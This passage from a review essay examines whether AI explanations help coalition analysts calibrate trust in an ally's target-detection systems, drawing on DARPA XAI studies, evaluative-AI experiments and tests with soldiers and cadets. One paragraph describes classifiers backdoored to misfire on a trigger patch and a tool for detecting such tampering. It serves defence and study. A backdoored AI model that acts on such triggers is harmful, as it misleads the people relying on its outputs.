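Explanations address only the opacity, and they could worsen the shortage of time because someone has to read them. Lin-Greenberg recommends formal agreements, common data standards, joint exercises and authority delegated in advance. NATO took similar steps in the late 1970s, when improvements in Warsaw Pact forces cut the time its leaders would have to respond to an expected attack from a week to four days. It gave its commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improved its communications and held more exercises. But delegating authority is risky, because a junior commander may use force in a way the allies did not want.

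Lin-Greenberg's main example of military distrust does not show that explanations would help. The head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command was unwilling to rely on AI to analyse drone video because it was not yet consistently accurate. An explanation might have helped to find individual mistakes, but the general objected to how many there were.

A useful track record may not take long to build, since by the calculation above, 90 correct results in 100 checks give a standard deviation of about 0.03. Finding out what each vehicle really was is harder, and may be impossible if it drives away. A could share its own test results, but they may come from a different climate or involve a different enemy. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* similarly argues that hospitals should require evidence that a system's probability estimates are reliable in the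 setting where clinicians will use it.

Explanations also need to be tested. An analyst who sees a heatmap highlight the trees instead of the vehicle will suspect an error, but can only guess how often this pattern indicates one until someone has checked a number of such cases. An explanation may help analysts sort correct flags from false ones, but it does not show how many false flags to expect. It can therefore supplement shared training and testing, but is a poor replacement for them.

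More recent theory treats explanation and shared experience as parts of one process. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a computer simulation of a person and an AI system that learn from each other during a mission. It tracks the person's expertise and workload, the AI's competence and authority, their shared understanding of the situation, and trust. In the simulation, trust depends on how the AI performs compared with the person and on the quality of its explanations.

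Maathuis and Cools applied the simulation to a hypothetical hour in which planners weigh the benefits of a cyber-attack on an air-defence network against the harm to a city's civilians. Expertise, competence and shared understanding improved for 30 minutes, but trust later collapsed even though the AI's explanations were fairly detailed. They attribute the collapse to uncertainty in the environment, but their equation for trust does not include uncertainty, which could affect trust only indirectly, by limiting the AI's competence. The simulation shows what follows from their assumptions and contains no data from real teams. They also cite an experiment with human–robot rescue teams in which structured joint learning improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

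### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) objects to the usual form of explainable AI, in which a system makes a recommendation and then justifies it. He compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what they think is the right decision and argues for it. Miller wants decision aids to behave like another friend, Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it.

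The argument starts from the observation that experts tend to think of a few likely answers and then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation interrupts this process because people may fixate on it, and the explanation makes this worse by giving only the reasons for the recommendation. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

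In the launcher case, A's system might list a launcher, a crane truck and a tanker as plausible instead of reporting only "launcher, 80 per cent". B's analyst could then ask for the evidence on each. The long tube would count for the launcher, and the lack of an escort might count against it. This would make better use of the analyst's local knowledge. But the evidence would still come from A's model, so if the model had learned to rely on camouflage, the system would list camouflage as evidence.

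Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, give a way to calculate the weight of such evidence. They divide the probability of seeing a feature if a hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false, and take the logarithm. If 60 per cent of launchers have a raised tube but only 20 per cent of other vehicles do, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so the tube supports "launcher". A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the hypothesis. If the features are independent, the user can add up their weights. The user can also set a weight to zero, as a doctor might for thick hair in an image of a skin lesion, and B's analyst could do the same for camouflage. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that presents evidence for and against different diagnoses in images of skin cancer.

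Miller acknowledged that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several hypotheses takes more effort. The approach is meant for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the user has time to explore. It could suit an analyst who has an hour to study one suspicious vehicle, but not one who must clear 300 flags before a convoy leaves.

Experiments have given mixed support for evaluative AI. Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge house prices and found that showing evidence for every option, rather than a recommendation with its evidence, made answers more accurate and reduced over-reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate whether others earned more than the median income. Those who could call up evidence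 for and against had the worst average score, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round, much as Miller had feared. The AI was not significantly better than the participants at the task, so it could offer them little help.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a certain theme was present, looking for an effect that accuracy scores can miss. Accuracy was about the same with or without AI recommendations, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation. People who knew more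 about the task were better at it, but their standard of evidence shifted just as much.

With a similar shift, B's analyst would report more crane trucks to the commander as launchers and miss fewer real launchers, even if the total number of errors stayed the same. This is not always worse. The participants who worked without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations made them only somewhat less reluctant. How much evidence an analyst should require depends on how harmful a mistaken strike would be compared with a missed launcher. Commanders can set that standard deliberately, but they may not notice if a partner's display has changed it.

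## User experiments in the DARPA programme

DARPA's teams had to test their explanations on people, whereas the alliance's researchers mostly reasoned about what explanations would do for users. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021 by Turek, one of the programme's leaders, puts the total at 12,700 participants. Explanations helped some of them understand an AI system and work with it. The best results came when researchers taught people how to use the explanations, on tasks designed so that understanding the AI would be useful.

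### How the teams scored an explanation

In the programme's first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment, following a template from the Naval Research Laboratory. Gunning and Aha list problems as varied as answering questions about photographs, recognising activities in cooking videos and playing Atari games. The teams could pick problems that suited their methods, which makes their results hard to compare. The most useful comparison was between users with and without explanations in the same experiment.

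*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by the programme's psychologists Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, sets out ways to score the results. The table summarises the main measures, including correctability, which is optional.

| Measure | How researchers can score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users rate statements about the explanation, such as whether it has enough detail | People may like an explanation that is wrong |
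| Mental model | Users predict what the system will do, or describe how it works | Predicting an output is different from knowing whether it is right |
| Task performance | Researchers count correct decisions, misses and false alarms, and measure speed | A good score may be due to the AI and not the explanation |
| Appropriate trust | Users answer questions about trust during the task, and researchers check when they rely on the system | What people say about trust may not match what they do |
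| Correctability | Researchers record how easily users find and fix errors | Fixing one error may cause another |

One of these scores can improve while another worsens. Suppose that A's detector flags 100 vehicles, of which 90 are launchers. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 80 of the 90 correct flags and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 2 wrong flags is also correct, so the analyst makes 82 correct decisions. With explanations, the analyst accepts 88 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, which makes 89 correct decisions. Task performance has improved, but the analyst also accepts more of the detector's errors. An experiment that measured only accuracy would miss this increase in over-reliance.

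Mental models are harder to score because researchers must first get participants to express them. One method is to break an expert's explanation into parts and count how many appear in the participant's version. Hoffman and colleagues' sample explanation of a car's cruise control has ten concepts, such as the car's speed, and seven relations between them. Asking participants to predict the system's next output is quicker, though researchers should also ask them how confident they are and why.

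Hoffman and colleagues recommended using more than one method because the results can conflict. In earlier research, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. Operators of a simulated industrial process could perform well with a limited or wrong understanding of it. B's analyst might likewise do well with A's detector while misunderstanding it, then do worse when conditions changed.

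None of the measures sets a threshold for acceptable performance, which depends on the task. Hoffman and colleagues observe that a surgeon who succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of carpal tunnel operations may be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90 per cent success rate would be exceptional. A defence ministry would have to decide how many crane trucks its analysts may mistakenly report as launchers.

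### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. This feeling is unreliable because people sometimes overestimate their understanding of complex systems and notice the gaps only when they try to explain how those systems work. Many users may also be content with a shallow explanation, and may choose a system that offers one over a system that offers none.

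The team tested its satisfaction scale on only eight students and junior researchers, who rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The scale can therefore probably identify a plainly poor explanation, but a fluent, detailed one that misdescribes the model would be harder to detect.

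People do not always examine an explanation closely. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience to them was small. An analyst with 300 flags to clear might likewise accept each explanation with little scrutiny.

### Results across the programme

About 85 per cent of the participants, 10,800 people, took part without supervision, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. Online studies can recruit enough people to detect small effects, but workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry. Supervised sessions allow more training.

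Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that did not. Whether explanations improved task performance was less certain. They helped only when the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. Users' scores could also change over time, so a test after an hour's use might not show how people would behave after a month.

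The finding about wrong outputs is the most encouraging for trust calibration, but Turek gives no effect sizes and does not say how many experiments support it. The slide cites the May 2019 evaluation of the programme's first phase, so the conclusions may rest largely on early work.

The condition about difficulty is reasonable, because an analyst who can plainly see a launcher needs no help. But researchers can also use it to explain away almost any null result, unless they decide before the experiment what counts as difficult enough.

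Turek also reported that people trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could advise it in words than when it only explained itself. The advice made the car safer, so at least some of the extra trust was probably justified. The result suggests that letting users correct a system deserved more attention.

### Defending a base with an unreliable AI

Charles River Analytics ran one of the experiments that most resembled a military mission, using the science-fiction war game StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a map on which two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemies. The player could control both groups or hand one to an AI. Each surviving marine earned 20 points, and the base's supply depot earned up to 100 more.

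The researchers deliberately made the AI perform badly in about a third of the waves. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd, the AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. A player who understood this rule could take control in those waves, or lure the enemy out of that quarter so that the AI worked properly.

Participants, who had typically played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, did the task alone and then with the AI. Next, they studied explanations in a replay of the game before playing with the AI again. They could select any of the AI's actions and see what had led to it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. Another display predicted how well the AI would perform.

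After receiving the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. They were better at choosing when to use it, and the researchers often saw them move their own marines to keep the AI out of trouble. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. Their account does not give the number of participants or the size of the gain.

The design also made explanations more likely to help. The faults followed exact rules that a person could learn, and they occurred often enough for knowing the rules to be useful. A user could learn much less from the errors of a launcher detector that is wrong three times in a hundred, for unrelated reasons.

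Practice may also have contributed to the gain, because participants saw the explanations late in the session. Experience can matter a good deal in such experiments. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of AI that recognises activities in videos, cites research in which the order of right and wrong outputs affected people's understanding and performance more than explanations did.

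After the AI failed a few times, several participants called it "terrible" and were reluctant to use it even in waves where it would have helped. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many talked about the AI as if it were a person, describing it as "scared of the big enemies" or attributing simple behaviour to clever tactics.

The researchers responded with a guided tutorial in which participants read explanations aloud, said what each one meant and studied contrasting examples of good and bad play. The improvement therefore came from explanations combined with coaching. B's analysts might not do as well if A supplied its detector with the same kind of display but no instructor.

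An earlier version of the experiment had failed because the AI needed more tactics than anyone could explain to a non-expert in the hour or so available. Druce and colleagues concluded that a simpler, more predictable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that people cannot follow.

Another failure came from the AI itself, a system the team had trained to play the Atari game Amidar. It seemed to dodge enemies with some skill, but the researchers could not get sensible explanations of its moves. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited. The system had memorised good moves for familiar situations, which Druce and colleagues compare to an actor storming out of a room because the script says so. It had no general strategy to explain.

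This failure could be useful to an ally. If small, harmless changes to an image make A's detector behave erratically, B has learned something important even without a good explanation. B could run that test itself with a working copy of the model.

### A method for using explanations

Oregon State University tested explanations of a simpler game, in which an AI-controlled tank chooses which of four areas to attack. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, report that 124 people watched the tank make 14 decisions. Each participant saw either no explanation, a saliency map, bars showing the types of reward the AI predicted from each choice, or both the map and the bars. Participants predicted each decision before seeing it, and at the end of the two-hour session they described in writing how the AI worked.

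Only participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions of the AI than those who saw no explanation. Reward bars helped more than saliency maps with predictions, but accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. The researchers found no evidence that predictions improved over time. Participants could therefore describe the AI better and still be unable to predict its next action.

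The researchers suspected that people could not make sense of an AI that lacked a coherent model of the game it was playing. They built another system that planned several moves ahead, and showed its possible moves and their predicted results as a branching diagram. The 11 students who saw the full diagram made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who saw only the immediate options made 20. This shows that the first group used the explanations more, though some of the comments could have been wrong.

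The clearest improvement came from adapting the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In the university's version, participants say what they think the AI should do, watch what it does, explain the difference and record what they have learned.

To test the review method, the researchers asked experienced players of strategy games to find ten flaws in an AI's reasoning. All the players received the same explanations, but only some followed the review. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct.

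Since both groups saw the same explanations, the improvement came from how people used them. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of education. The programme's psychologists also looked to teaching, and Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists a 2021 article that draws lessons from tutoring software. A coalition could use such reviews in joint exercises, where B's analysts would work through A's past flags before they have to rely on new ones. The experiment does not show that people would make better decisions in the two minutes before a strike.

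### X-rays and tampered models

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked with radiologists on image analysis. Their system checked images for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. To explain a decision, the software selected the training examples that would best teach a user why the system had reached it. According to Turek, radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition.

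This is a good result for the mental model, but it does not show whether the radiologists made better diagnoses. A person who knows that the system will answer "yes" still has to decide whether "yes" is correct. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers often relied on substitute tasks, such as predicting the system's answer, and rarely measured how well people and AI performed together on actual decisions. For the launcher, researchers would have to check whether analysts pass on the right reports.

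Carnegie Mellon University built a tool to help people detect the kind of deliberate tampering that worried the US–UK alliance. An attacker can train an image classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears, such as a coloured patch. The tool generates altered images that help a person guess the pattern and test that guess. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the available automated detection systems.

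B could use a similar tool to inspect a model from A, or one that A had bought elsewhere. But the reported comparison was with automated systems alone. To separate the effect of the explanations from the person's skill, the researchers would also need to test people without the tool.

### What people prefer

The US–UK alliance helped to fund a separate experiment on which explanations people prefer. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) reports 4,970 answers from 455 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed an input, the label a neural network had given it, and explanations from two methods. Participants chose the explanation they thought was better. The inputs were small photographs, tweets, spoken words and recordings of heartbeats.

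People chose explanations that showed similar training examples in 89.6 per cent of comparisons for photographs, 84.8 per cent for heartbeats and 70.9 per cent for spoken words. They would choose a method as popular as its rivals about half the time. They chose saliency maps in only 39.4 per cent of comparisons for photographs. For tweets, people preferred LIME, which highlights individual words and shows whether they made the tweet seem positive or negative. They chose LIME in 70.4 per cent of comparisons and examples in 43.7 per cent.

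The software finds its examples by comparing activity inside the network. If *a* is the list of activity values for the new image and *t* the list for a training image, their similarity is

(*a* · *t*) / (|*a*| |*t*|).

The top line multiplies the matching values and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the values in each list. The similarity is 1 if the two patterns are the same apart from their strength. B's analyst would see the vehicles whose patterns in A's network are most similar to the new vehicle's. If the network relies on camouflage, these may be different types of vehicle painted the same way.

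Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that the results show which explanations appeal to non-experts and do not establish that any method is superior. In their example, the explanation for a photograph of an aeroplane highlights the sky. People might prefer to see the plane highlighted, and so rate the explanation poorly even if it correctly shows that the network relied on the sky. They would need to know about that fault before using the network on aircraft parked at an airfield.

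The winning method for images shows people the training data, which A wants to keep secret. Jeyakumar and colleagues also see a privacy risk in this. LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but it can give different explanations when run again on the same input, which would be a problem for an inquiry trying to reconstruct what the analyst saw.

### From game players to allied analysts

Most of these experiments used game players, students or paid online workers. The radiologists were specialists, but their work was medical. According to Gunning and Aha, the Palo Alto Research Center planned to test explanations of a simulated drone on drone operators and analysts, which would have been closer to military use. Serving analysts could get more from an explanation because they know which features of a vehicle matter. They might also need it less, or trust their own judgement too much to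 read it.

None of the experiments described here used classified data or gave participants a system from another country. Participants saw everything the researchers wanted to show them, whereas A might remove the sensitive parts of an explanation before B's analyst received it. The DARPA teams planned to test partial explanations, leaving out parts to learn which ones helped. A coalition could use the same method to study the effect of security restrictions, by leaving out whatever its rules forbid and measuring how much worse its analysts perform.

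The programme also ended in 2021, before language models came into wide use. Its image classifiers are still a reasonable stand-in for a launcher detector, but they are a poorer guide to the language models that NATO can connect to Maven. Players thought a simple game AI was scared, and people may be even quicker to see human motives in a model that answers questions in fluent prose.

More recent experiments have returned to whether people use explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines how closely people read explanations, what leads them to change a decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and whether the explanations help them tell when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Satisfaction* studies explanations that give people something to act on, along with "placebic" ones, which look like reasons but contain little information. Placebic explanations are a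 useful check, because any explanation may make people feel better informed or slow down and think. If B's analysts did just as well with a placebic explanation, A would have no reason to risk revealing its secrets in a real one.

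## Experiments and surveys on when people rely on AI

An explanation can lead an analyst to accept more of an AI system's outputs. The analyst is relying on the system better if the additional outputs are right and worse if they are wrong, so experiments on trust calibration count accepted right and wrong outputs separately.

### Counting what people accept

Suppose country A's model labels 100 images as "launcher" or "no launcher" and gets 80 of them right. Country B's analyst accepts 72 of the 80 right labels and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two labels, the analyst also gets the right answer by rejecting the other 6 wrong ones, which makes 78 correct decisions. Rejecting 8 of the 80 right labels is an under-reliance rate of 10 per cent, and accepting 14 of the 20 wrong ones is an over-reliance rate of 70 per cent. The table adds two possible explanations.

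| What the analyst sees | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 72 | 14 | 10% | 70% | 78 |
| Label and a persuasive explanation | 76 | 19 | 5% | 95% | 77 |
| Label and an explanation that exposes errors | 74 | 6 | 7.5% | 30% | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of accepted labels from 86 to 95, but the analyst now accepts 95 per cent of both right and wrong labels, and so no longer distinguishes between them. Anyone who measured trust by acceptance would still call this a success. The other explanation lowers acceptance to 80 and adds ten correct decisions.

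When shown only the label, the analyst rejected 14 labels, eight of which were right. Accepting every label would have been better, giving 80 correct decisions. The analyst and the model together do better than the model alone only with the explanation that exposes errors.

Both over-reliance and under-reliance on automated systems have killed people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, so over-reliance can also kill allies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of under-reliance. According to that paper, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988,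 but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

In most laboratory experiments, participants give their own answer, see the AI's answer and can then change their mind. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses two measures of reliance. The switch percentage is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The agreement percentage is how often their final answer matches the AI's, and it can be high even among people who ignore the AI, because they may reach the same answer on their own. Neither measure shows whether people switched at the right times, so researchers also need to know which of the AI's answers were correct.

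### How much an agent should disclose

In the mid-2010s, US Army researchers studied how much information a software agent should show the person working with it. Their approach, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, adds information in steps. An agent might show only its plan, its plan and reasons, or its plan and reasons along with the outcome it predicts and the uncertainty involved.

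In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) measured how different levels of agent transparency affected participants' performance, trust and workload as they each commanded several types of unmanned vehicle on missions. Participants found the interface more usable when it showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of a similar interface and of one for infantry soldiers working with a ground robot. The more information the agents provided, the better the teams performed and the better people calibrated their trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) also found, in two studies, that transparency had benefits and did not necessarily increase workload. Trust stopped rising when the interface also showed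 the agent's uncertainty. This may be a good result, since people should sometimes trust an agent less when it is uncertain.

Other experiments from the same period were less encouraging. In one, operators became less complacent when they saw the agent's reasoning, but more complacent when they also received information that created ambiguity, and their performance and trust calibration suffered. In a second experiment, operators had more information about their surroundings, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to their complacency. Some researchers found that trust rose only when the agent disclosed uncertainty, while others found that showing its reasoning raised trust and disclosing uncertainty had no further effect.

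The result on ambiguity suggests that giving B's analyst as much information as possible could be a mistake. If the display lists the three sensors behind a flag and the age of each reading, an analyst who does not know whether a six-hour-old radar reading matters may stop weighing the evidence and accept the label.

### Confidence scores and explanations compared

Zhang and colleagues tested a confidence score and an explanation on the same task. They recruited 72 people on Mechanical Turk and asked them to predict whether people profiled in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. After 20 practice profiles they judged 40 more, which the researchers chose so that the model's confidence was very high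 for some and close to chance for others.

Half of the participants saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as correct 8 times out of 10 for similar people. They switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, and seemed to trust it slightly less than the other participants did when its confidence was below 60 per cent. Participants who saw no score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The score had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to delegate the prediction to the model before seeing its answer.

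Confidence scores improved trust calibration but not accuracy. Participants on their own were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. The profiles that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so when a low score gave participants reason to doubt the model, their own answers were no better.

B's analyst would have the same problem with a blurred image. A score of 55 per cent is a good reason to distrust the label "launcher", but if the analyst cannot identify the vehicle either, only another source will help. The analyst has an advantage when they have information the model lacks, for example that a local construction company owns a fleet of crane trucks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from one version of their model and telling participants it was missing. This made no significant difference, but that version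 was almost as accurate as the full model (83 per cent against 84), so the extra fact was of little use to participants.

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart showing how far each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. They calculated this with the Shapley method, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to their contributions. People with the chart relied on the model about as much as people with no extra information, whatever the model's confidence, and their decisions were no more accurate. But only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence against explanations is therefore much weaker than the evidence for confidence scores.

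The results seem to conflict with an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's decisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the AI in that study was right 87 per cent of the time and the people only 51 per cent. Participants accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, and their scores rose because most of the answers were right.

The launcher figures can show how this happens. If an explanation raises the analyst's acceptance rate by five percentage points for both right and wrong labels, the analyst accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 78 to 81, though the analyst is no better at spotting errors. If the enemy then disguises its launchers and the model gets only 40 labels in 100 right, the same acceptance rates lead to 54 correct decisions without the explanation and 53 with it. An experiment with an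 accurate model could therefore make an explanation look useful when it only increases trust, and the harm would appear only when the model got worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, as B's analyst does with 78 correct decisions to the model's 80. Combinations did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan, Malone and Almaatouq's business school. If this pattern holds, adding a person will improve results on fewer tasks as models get better, unless the person can tell which outputs are wrong.

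This average covers AI assistance with or without explanations. Pooled results from experiments on explanations are not much more favourable. People who received an AI's output with an explanation performed better than people working alone, but not better than people who received only the output.

### Recent experiments with military personnel

Few of those experiments involved soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is an exception that also tested something close to an explanation. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets.

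Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information closed this gap. A reader's comment on the Schneier page describes the added detail as three points of source data. If so, participants saw some of the intelligence behind a recommendation, which is different from an explanation of how the model weighed it.

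The researchers found no sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, though Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study. Comparing human and AI sources would also miss over-reliance on AI if officers approved too many strikes from both. The reported results measure how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether they chose the right ones. The added detail raised acceptance, but these results do not show whether it did so in the way that leads to 77 correct decisions in the launcher table or in a way that improves on 78.

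The finding also seems to clash with press reports from the war in Gaza that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that these early reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. In that case, an explanation on the operator's screen would come too late, because commanders had already made the important decision about reliance when they set the policy.

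Australian cadets went further than the Israeli participants and seemed to ignore the AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment from August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong.

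Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no significant difference to how often cadets made the correct decision. The task was hard enough for a correct label to be useful. In one series of clips, cadets were much more likely to make a mistake when the stranger was carrying a camera than when he had a rifle, and a correct label should have helped them with the camera.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer to trust what they see for themselves. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. The sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But it shows that a warning can be too general to be useful. Telling B's analyst that A's detector "may be wrong" does not help the analyst decide when to doubt it, and the analyst might reasonably ignore the detector.

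### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn carried out the broadest international experiment, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

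People's background in AI affected how often they followed it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

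A switch is not necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice could be right. The curve shows who defers to an AI, but that alone does not show over-reliance. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence of calibration. Among them, people with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

The result on testing may be the most useful one for a coalition. People who already trusted AI were much more likely to follow an algorithm when it was described as well tested, but the description mattered less to people with below-average trust in AI. One country's test results might therefore do little to persuade the analysts in another country who most doubt the system.

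Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong on an easy image, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other group.

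Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft on the practice images, while the comparison group identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. This could also explain the difference, because someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. The comparison group had also taken part in 2022, before AI tools became so familiar.

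Kahn and colleagues report similar rates of "algorithm aversion" (rejecting correct AI advice) among cadets (44.4 per cent) and the public (45.1 per cent). These figures are probably misleading. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, and the totals suggest that they included cases where the participant was already right. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

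Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, but the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, so cadets gained nothing by believing the description. This shows that future officers take claims about testing seriously, which is sensible only if the claims are accurate and the tests resemble the conditions the officers face.

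### What officers say they trust

Surveys can cover features that would be hard to build into an experiment. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. In this conjoint survey, officers judged hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate the effect of each feature. Their trust depended on a combination of the system's technical features, how forces would use it and its oversight.

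*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion about service members' willingness to work alongside AI in a war with a powerful adversary. Their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, how effective they seemed and how well regulated they were. A coalition can agree on oversight and proven effectiveness before an operation, and neither requires an explanation of each output.

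An officer's opinion of an imaginary system is a poor guide to what the officer will do with a real one. The West Point cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers than the comparison group. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI was more accurate than people. These attitudes don't show whether a cadet can recognise a wrong label.

Few studies compare soldiers from different countries. In a version of the 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko notes that studies of Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI had not specifically addressed trust in working with machines. The recent experiments with Israeli, Australian and American participants used different tasks, so they cannot show whether one country's forces trust AI more than another's. Horowitz and Kahn used the same task in all nine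 countries, but their main results combine the countries.

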